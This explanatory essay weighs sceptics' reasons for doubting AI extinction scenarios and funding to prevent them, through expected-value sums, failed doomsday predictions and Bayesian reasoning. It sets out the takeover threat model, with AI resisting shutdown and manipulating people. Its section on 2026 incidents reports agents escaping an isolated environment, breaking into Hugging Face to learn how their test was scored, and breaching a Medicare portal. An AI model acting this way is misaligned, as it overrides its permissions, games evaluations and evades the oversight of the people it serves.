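# Why sceptics distrust AI doomsday scenarios, and how that distrust affects support for existential-risk funding

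## What do sceptics of AI doomsday scenarios doubt?

An AI doomsday scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such an outcome is likely and bad enough to deserve substantial money or new policy now. Many people who hear this argument are sceptics, meaning that they give the scenarios, or spending to prevent them, much less weight than the advocates do. Some sceptics think the scenarios are far-fetched, while others cannot find an error in the argument but still decline to pay for prevention. Many sceptics work as AI developers, and sceptics do not necessarily think AI is harmless.

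Advocates call the danger they have in mind existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The definition covers more than extinction because, as Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts worry at least as much about some outcomes that leave people alive. An example would be a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent. In arguments about AI, though, most people on both sides mean extinction.

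### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to existential catastrophe. In one, people use AI to cause the harm. For example, a terrorist group could get expert help from an AI system to make a pathogen deadlier than any in nature.

The other route, in which the system itself escapes control, gets more attention and involves several steps of reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so a powerful system may end up with a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and protects the goal from alteration, so systems with very different goals would tend to do all three, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system that can improve its own design may quickly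 pass human ability and become a superintelligence, better than people at nearly every mental task. When its makers notice the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch the system off, the system has a reason to resist and the ability to win.

### The case for paying to prevent it

The argument for funding is a multiplication:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × lives at stake

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and its backers claim that it lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected lives saved, at $1,250 each. The 800,000 is an average, because the programme will very probably change nothing but has a very small chance of saving everybody.

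Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. If 10 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the same one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction would save an expected one billion lives, at a cost of $1 each.

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the cost of saving a life with malaria bednets, one of the best-evidenced ways to do so, at about $4,000. Their paper is the standard statement of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. Ten trillion is cautious compared with their lowest estimate, 100 trillion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives that estimate from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years at ten billion lives a century. Bostrom's most conservative number is a hundred times higher than 100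 trillion.

The figure of 0.01 percentage points is the product of the probability of the catastrophe and the share of that risk which the money removes. For example, cutting a 1 per cent risk by one hundredth lowers it by 0.01 points. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI this century at 0.1 per cent or more, a figure they set below the 1 to 10 per cent typical of expert judgement, and they guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least one hundredth of it. Multiplying the two minimums gives 0.001 points, a tenth of the reduction in the example. They concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimates of this kind.

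| Reduction in extinction risk from $1 billion | Cost per expected life, counting 8 billion living people | Cost per expected life, counting 10 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $1,250 | $1 |
| 0.001 percentage points | $12,500 | $10 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | $125,000 | $100 |

For a donor who counts only people alive today, the programme does as much good as bednets if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 points, so the donor has to believe it is fairly effective. If the donor also counts future people, the threshold falls to 0.0000025 points, and they can support the programme even if they expect it to have very little effect.

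### Where a doubter can leave the argument

Sceptics may reject the probability assigned to a doomsday scenario, distrust the reasoning behind that estimate, doubt that the funded programme works, give less weight to the people it is meant to help, or suspect the motives of those asking for money.

The most familiar doubt is about the probability of catastrophe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that AI will improve gradually, that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that many well-behaved systems will keep the bad ones in check. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the most pessimistic advocates, answers that extinction allows no second attempt, so a history of recoveries is poor evidence. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI will depend on people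 for electricity, chips and repairs until the whole economy runs without them, which leaves many points at which people could step in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into supplying what it lacks. Their reply is sound if such a system arrives before anyone has learned to handle weaker ones, which LeCun denies. In the example, the bottom row of the table shows the result for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent but still grants that the programme removes a hundredth of it.

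Other sceptics may have no probability of their own to offer but distrust how the advocates reached theirs. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios depend on many if-then steps and fail if any one of them does. When Field (2025) asked AI experts to read a short passage on AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. Bostrom accepts that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement, but he thinks the uncertainty is a reason for more concern. If an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake is much larger, and most of the real risk may come from that possible mistake. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that nothing will happen,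 but it does not establish the 0.01 points.

Even people who fear AI can doubt that the programme works. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, has compared safety work on machines that nobody yet understands to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Yampolskiy describes an "AI safety skeptic" who accepts the danger but thinks safe AI is impossible, which implies that the programme removes almost none of the risk, however large it is. The programme could also speed up the technology it was meant to control, in which case the expected number of lives saved would be negative. In the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor sympathetic to the cause says it is unclear whether past efforts, apart from recruiting and training researchers, have done more good than harm.

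Sceptics can also reject the assumption in Bostrom's calculation that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. They can still worry about extinction because, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, a catastrophe would be terrible for two separate reasons: it could kill billions of living people, and it could end humanity's future. Leaving future people out of the calculation raises the price in the example from $1 to $1,250, which is still lower than the price for bednets. This doubt does not defeat the example on its own, but it does when combined with a smaller effect, such as the one Greaves and MacAskill themselves use, which brings the price to $12,500. The size of the future is also open to dispute, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics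 of existential risk* that advocates have inflated the value of reducing the risk.

Motives matter, even though they are not part of the multiplication, because a listener has to take nearly every number in it on trust. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion from the harm that AI does now, spread by people with heavy investments in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that such talk had driven the boom in AI investment and found none; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Yampolskiy makes the opposite charge, that AI researchers whose careers depend on unhindered progress have their own reasons to find the danger implausible.

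### Doubting the risk and doubting the spending

A sceptic can oppose funding work to prevent AI-caused extinction and still believe it could happen. In their essay, Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely but "not an impossibility", and they want some research on it to continue. They oppose ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, because governments pass only so many laws a year and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. They compare it to a large asteroid strike, which everyone agrees could end civilisation but which societies spend relatively little on preventing.

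Field found the same separation in a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent thought those risks overstated. Another question found that 42 per cent thought artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far off to worry about. At least a fifth of the sample must have believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, and these two views are compatible. However, only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

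A more theoretical argument against the spending is that AI becomes dangerous because of careless designers, reckless users and weak regulators, and that society has good reason to correct those faults anyway. Separate money for scenarios of AI takeover would then add little. Swoboda and colleagues answer that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios. That seems right, though it justifies little more than a research budget.

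People's willingness to pay to reduce the risk may also not match how large they think it is. Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent may see nothing useful to fund, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent may still want to insure against it. Pollsters therefore need to ask about the two separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, asked separately how large people thought the risk was and how high a priority they gave to reducing it.

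### Sceptics who disagree with one another

Yampolskiy's survey sorts objections to AI risk into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Some of the objections contradict each other. For example, some sceptics say that superintelligence is impossible, while others say that it will arrive and be benevolent. Some say that nobody can make AI safe, while others say that the problem is so easy it will solve itself. A few would let AI win if it is smarter than humans.

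A sceptic can give weight to two objections that exclude each other without being inconsistent. For example, someone might see a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible and a 20 per cent chance that it is possible and benign. Because both cannot be true, these add up to a 50 per cent chance of safety. An advocate who refutes one objection has therefore answered only some of the sceptics, and perhaps only part of what each of them thinks.

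Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogue sceptics' objections in *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*, but Yampolskiy is a partisan in the debate. He likens scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, and by Field's account he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun puts it near zero. The survey rightly separates outright denial from doubt about the extent of the danger, but it then sorts the objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved. This assumes that the objections are wrong, which a survey could have examined. The comparison with climate change denial is also weak because, as Yampolskiy himself says, superintelligent systems do not exist, so nobody can test them.

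Field found two clusters among the experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off, while others see it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who knew the safety literature less well tended towards the tool view. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. However, the correlation between knowing that term and calling the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), and scepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry implausible rarely read up on it. Reading a passage by an advocate produced no change in opinion that Field could distinguish from chance.

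In a larger study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into chains of premises, then compared the optimists with the pessimists. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The optimists' reasons varied. Ten of their chains rested on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six on the idea that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved. About 40 per cent of the disagreements at the root of the dispute concerned what causes what, 26 per cent what will happen, and only 11 per cent values.

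Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 extracted chains and had reservations about four, so the method seems reliable at that stage. Its result gives some reason to hope that evidence will narrow the gap, at least over how probable the scenario is, but it helps less with decisions about funding. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but two people who agree on that can still differ a thousandfold over what a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing it is worth.

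## Do failed predictions of doom count against the next one?

Many sceptics distrust AI doomsday scenarios because people have often predicted the end of civilisation and it has not ended. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He traces the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. In the Second World War, bombers flattened cities and about 7 per cent of Europe's people died, which Landau-Taylor reckons is close to the toll of the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. Civilisation survived, and Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war populations in about a decade.

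Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming, and now they fear AI. Landau-Taylor, who writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", finds much the same sequence each time. Scholars describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some then paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

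A sceptic can use this argument without finding any error in the case for AI risk. If people readily believe such predictions whether or not they are true, the popularity of the latest one is poor evidence for it. Landau-Taylor claims little more than that. He accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918, and he wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. But when a predicted catastrophe has not happened, the forecast may have been wrong, people may have acted on it in time, or the danger may still be there.

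### Five warnings and what became of them

The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, while new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests across Asia. Ehrlich had written that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, so he cannot claim the larger harvests as a success for his warning.

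In 1980 Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would cost more in 1990, after inflation. The loser would pay the difference. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost, though his forecast of famine was still wrong.

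The year-2000 bug was expected to strike on 1 January 2000 because many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from faulty bills to failed power grids and a world recession. Governments and companies spent a sum usually put at $300 billion or more on repairs, and little broke when the date came. Some faults got through, including one that led a laboratory in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Programmers had found and fixed a great many others, so the warning did prevent harm. But Italy and Russia, which prepared much less than Britain or the United States, had little more trouble, which suggests that the worst predictions were wrong and that some of the money was wasted.

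The warning about the ozone layer was correct, and people acted on it. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer over the following decades. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase down the gases. A 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists showed that without controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Landau-Taylor lists replacing these gases among the problems that industrial society was able to solve. It solved this one because chemists had warned about it, so the fact that the predicted damage was avoided does not count against their forecast.

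Some forecasts of nuclear war have failed, but the question of whether it will happen remains open. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and he was wrong. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, as Howard (2026) notes in *Envisioning a Post-Nuclear, Post-Digital Future*. The setting is its keepers' opinion rather than a measurement. Landau-Taylor considers nuclear winter discredited as well, partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. He dismisses it too quickly. Sunlight heated the smoke from those fires and lifted it high into the stratosphere, as the theory of nuclear winter requires, and climate scientists who study nuclear war took some encouragement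 from this.

Pandemic warnings failed several times before one came true. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived. In 2005 a senior United Nations official warned that bird flu could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but that strain has caused only several hundred confirmed deaths. Then in September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million. Covid-19 appeared within months and caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate. Dismissing the 2019 warning because of the earlier false alarms would have been a serious mistake.

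Of the five predictions, only Ehrlich's failed outright. Popular accounts of the year-2000 bug and of nuclear fallout were far more extreme than what most specialists said, so a sceptic who judges the popular accounts will count more failures than an advocate who judges the specialists' predictions.

### What twenty failures would imply

Suppose a sceptic settles on a list of 20 predictions that civilisation would end, all of them wrong. A rule devised by the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the rule of succession, turns such a record into a probability for the next case:

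probability = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = (0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%

The rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance, *p*, of coming true, and that the results are independent once *p* is fixed. It also assumes that, before any results come in, every value of *p* from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is tiny unless *p* is small. Averaging the possible values of *p*, each weighted by how probable it makes the 20 failures, gives 1/22.

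These assumptions fit doomsday predictions poorly. The predictions are not independent, since Ehrlich, by Landau-Taylor's account, was also a chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter. They are also not equally likely to be right, because a chemist's calculation differs from a preacher's vision. With no record to go on, the rule gives a prediction of doom a probability of one half, which is an odd starting point.

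A more plausible starting point, or prior, might be 1 per cent. Laplace's rule gives that estimate after 98 failures, so someone as confident in it as if they had seen those failures can treat the 20 failures as the 99th to the 118th, which lowers the estimate to 1/120. The table shows both starting points for records of different lengths. The costs are based on the programme from the previous section, which spends $1 billion to remove one hundredth of the risk, and the calculation includes only the 8 billion people now alive.

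| Failed predictions, with no success | Probability for the next, starting from 50% | Cost per expected life | Probability for the next, starting from 1% | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | $88 | 0.95% | $1,313 |
| 20 | 4.5% | $275 | 0.83% | $1,500 |
| 100 | 1.0% | $1,275 | 0.50% | $2,500 |

The record matters a great deal to someone who began by thinking doom as likely as not, but very little to someone who already thought it improbable. It doesn't rule out spending in either case. Every cost in the table is below the roughly $4,000 it takes to save a life with bednets, and under Laplace's original rule the list would need 318 failures before the programme cost as much per life saved as bednets. These costs assume the programme removes a hundredth of the risk, a figure Greaves and MacAskill offered as a guess. A sceptic who rejects that guess has a good reason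 to refuse the money, but that reason doesn't depend on the failed predictions of Ehrlich or Baldwin.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blog post, reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. It argues that past mistakes cannot justify dismissing every such worry and that the case about AI deserves at least modest resources. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, wrote a well-known chapter against doomsday thinking in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* discusses his reply that false alarms can themselves do great harm. His examples are the nuclear arms race and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which drew on fear of a hypothetical disaster. This is a strong argument against taking drastic measures on a 4.5 per cent chance, but a much weaker one against funding research.

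### Who chooses the comparison?

The figure of 1/22 also depends on which past cases are counted. Statisticians call the set of cases a reference class, and the mathematics does not determine which one is right. Landau-Taylor uses popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation. He mentions other scenarios, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanotechnology, but excludes them because they never caught on with the public. Choosing by popularity favours dramatic stories, and there is little reason to expect them to be accurate.

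Someone could instead compare AI with dangers that specialists identified in their own field, such as ozone loss, asbestos and leaded petrol, and find many correct warnings. Advocates often prefer to compare it with encounters between more and less capable groups, such as humans and the other great apes, in which the weaker side usually did badly. A sceptic might choose AI researchers' forecasts about AI, such as the 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

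Each side can therefore find a reference class of past predictions that supports what it already believed. It is fairer to choose the criteria before counting, and to choose ones that plausibly affect whether a warning comes true, such as whether anyone has observed the mechanism at work. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls that the ecologist Guy McPherson predicted there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle worries that people tired of such claims will dismiss warnings about AI from researchers like Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who put the odds of extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. McPherson and Hinton belong in the same class if the criterion is a frightening message, but not if it is knowledge of the technology in question. Hinton's knowledge does not guarantee that he is right, since the people who built earlier AI systems also misjudged them.

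Pooling cases from different decades also assumes that the danger has stayed constant. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* objects that the period with the lowest rates of violence can also have the greatest potential for a global disaster. Wars can become rarer while the worst possible war becomes larger. Nobody in 1932 could have destroyed civilisation by air, so Baldwin's failed prediction is weak evidence about weapons that came later.

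Repeating a warning does not make it fail again, but it is also easy to count the same prediction many times. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the warnings that made news in autumn 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, were not new, and points back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Evan Hubinger, who supported Coxon, put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent over the next decade, and that decade has barely begun. Sceptics can also fairly complain that a forecaster who gives a modest probability over a long period can hardly ever be proved wrong.

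*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, comes closer to a dated forecast. In one of its endings, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in the middle of 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November, remarks that 2027, which the authors had called the most likely year, is only about six weeks away. However, the passage that Landau-Taylor quotes from them shows that they meant the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, and their median estimates for that ranged from 2028 to 2032. If it does not arrive in 2027, they will have been wrong about the most likely year for the technology, but the 2030 date in their extinction scenario will still be years away.

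### Forecasts that nobody could see come true

A correct forecast of human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any list of extinction forecasts that people can read contains only failures and open cases, however dangerous the past was. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. It does not weaken the evidence from forecasts of famine or economic collapse, because those disasters would leave survivors. If Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine had been right, billions of people would have lived to know it.

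Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out how such an effect could mislead people in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Take a disaster, such as a giant asteroid strike, that has a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and suppose that humanity's ancestors would survive it with probability *Q*. Among the possible histories that leave observers, the share that contain the disaster is:

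*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, about 9 per cent of surviving observers will have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from their own history would put it at less than a fifth of its true size. The deadlier the disaster, the greater the error, and if nobody could survive it, no observer would ever find one in their past. On this argument, humanity's long survival is weak evidence about the risks most likely to end it.

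The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He denies that the unobservable histories bias an estimate in the way that leaving dead patients out of a medical trial would. The calculation above takes survival for granted, but survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose a player of Russian roulette thinks a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. He pulls the trigger 20 times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. He could never have observed the other outcome, yet he has excellent reason to think the gun is empty, because he would have survived a loaded one only about 2.6 per cent of the time. In the asteroid example, the probability of being alive with a clean past is 1 − *P* whatever the value of *Q*, so the shadow disappears once survival is counted as evidence.

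Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that in a large universe with many inhabited planets, observers would appear on the lucky ones however high the risk, so their existence is no surprise. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases. For a question about this planet, though, Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, because a Russian roulette player who learns that a thousand other people are playing should not change his mind about his own gun.

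Sceptics can therefore count human survival as evidence, but only about dangers that people have lived through. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that, given 200,000 years of human existence, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. No machine capable of defeating humanity existed in any of those years, so sceptics cannot draw reassurance about AI from Thomas's argument.

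Near misses can be more informative, because people survive to report them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an incident this serious happens once a decade and has a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent, and the world had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through the 80 years since 1945 without such a war. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. It is much stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which would have left a chance of under 2 per cent of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years. However, nobody can measure the one in ten chance assumed here, and some people see Petrov's decision as proof that the safeguards worked.

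Smaller disasters give more direct information about the risk of larger ones. Covid-19 did not threaten human extinction, but it showed how slowly governments react to a new disease and how fast laboratories can produce a vaccine, both of which would matter in a deadlier outbreak. AI had no comparable events until recently, so much of the argument has been about how capable the systems would become.

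### The sceptics' own predictions

Some sceptics have a poor record on that subject too. In June 2022 Pinker joined a long discussion about whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, would keep improving as companies made them larger. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, then a leading model, while Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders.

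Alexander, a psychiatrist and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and suggesting that bets should concern verifiable predictions, not audience votes. He stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous. According to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without proper constraints, and he recommends careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

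Alexander replied on his blog that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more capable. The 2022 examples included a sum about adding one trophy to two others, which GPT-3 got wrong and GPT-4 got right. Alexander concludes that people should now expect each generation of models to be better than the last. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for placing the limit just below human ability.

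Pinker's deeper objection is that intelligence is not one quantity that can grow without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" can mean several things. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on a given test. This makes it reasonable to call one model more intelligent than another, but it does not show how far a more intelligent system could get without experiments that take time.

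The rule of succession applies as easily to Pinker as to Ehrlich. After three mistaken doubts about progress, it gives a probability of 1/5 that the next will be right. That estimate is no more reliable than 1/22, because an opponent picked the three cases and they overlap. Pinker's mistakes do give a reason to discount his future claims about what AI will be unable to do. They are much weaker evidence about whether a capable system would turn on people, since his main reason for doubting this is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. A model's success at harder mathematics does not affect that reason. His complaint about speculative chains of reasoning, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted, also has to be judged separately.

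Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a commentary in Rand's imagined voice, Hollis Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 add

Events in the summer of 2026 gave both sides more concrete evidence to argue over. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a supposedly isolated environment in July. They communicated in ways the company had not anticipated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a portal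 of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people.

These incidents confirm that agents pursuing an ordinary task can take harmful steps nobody asked for, that they can coordinate in doing so, and that their makers can fail to notice. Advocates had long predicted this, and some sceptics had doubted it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test they were taking was scored. The break-in fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since it served an unremarkable goal, and is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a passive tool that does only what its owner wants.

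The incidents do not confirm that such systems could defeat people who were trying to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done. No one has shown that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had a plan beyond the task. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, sees the Medicare breach as proof that the real danger is mundane, and argues that the AI companies' preoccupation with a coming machine god makes that danger worse. Pinker, who counts unconstrained agents among the serious risks, can accept everything that happened in July without changing his mind about extinction.

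How much the incidents should change a sceptic's estimate depends on how much more probable they are if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not, which is called the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who accepts a probability of 1/22 from the historical record starts with odds of 1 to 21. If the ratio is 3, the odds rise to 3 to 21 and the probability to 12.5 per cent. If careless companies would produce such incidents almost as often in a world where AI never threatens humanity, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the probability would rise to 5.4 per cent. Both ratios are invented for illustration, and Alexander and Korman would presumably choose very different ones. Korman would find it harder to call an incident mundane if an agent kept control of computers and money for months while its makers tried to shut it down.

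## Is it reasonable to doubt an argument one cannot refute?

Some people follow the case for AI risk, find no mistake in it and still do not believe it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who challenged Pinker to a debate, takes the danger seriously, but he defended this kind of refusal in a well-known essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). In it he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him until he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right too, as did the rebuttals to those.

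Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless as evidence about ancient history, and he sided with the professors of archaeology.

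Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness". A person with epistemic learned helplessness, the version that concerns knowledge, agrees that an argument makes sense but refuses to change their mind. Scott Alexander thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, because otherwise any smooth-talking politician or swindler could argue them into anything.

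### What being convinced is worth

Alexander's reason is that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of being convinced if the claim is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false)

The part in brackets is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the AI incidents of 2026, except that the evidence is now the listener's own reaction. Suppose a listener starts with a 1 per cent probability that AI will cause human extinction, which is odds of 1 to 99. Arguments for true claims convince her 90 per cent of the time, and arguments for false claims 60 per cent of the time. The ratio is therefore 1.5, and being convinced should move her odds to 1.5 to 99, a probability of only about 1.5 per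 cent, even if she feels certain.

The result depends mostly on how often she is convinced by false arguments. If this happened only 10 per cent of the time, her probability would rise to 8.3 per cent. If it happened 1 per cent of the time, her probability would rise to 48 per cent. Few people have any idea of their own rate. Alexander got a rough measure of his by reading several incompatible theories and noticing how many he believed.

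An argument that fails to convince this listener should change her estimate more than one that convinces her. Arguments fail to convince her 10 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false, so an unconvincing argument would lower her probability from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

Whether she should pay depends on her initial estimate of the risk, which none of this settles. Counting only people now alive, the $1 billion programme from the first section costs $1,250 per expected life saved at a 1 per cent risk and about $840 at 1.5 per cent, both well below the $4,000 per life for bednets. If she had started at 0.1 per cent, hearing the argument would lower the cost from $12,500 to about $8,300, still more than bednets. A sceptic who declines to pay because clever arguments prove nothing is therefore relying on a low prior, and needs a separate reason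 for it.

### Evidence that a false claim would seldom produce

A prediction that comes true can raise a listener's confidence more than a persuasive essay can. If an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening when the advocates are right and a 20 per cent chance when they are wrong, seeing it happen multiplies the odds that they are right by 4. A listener who put the probability at 1.5 per cent after hearing the convincing argument would then raise it to 5.7 per cent.

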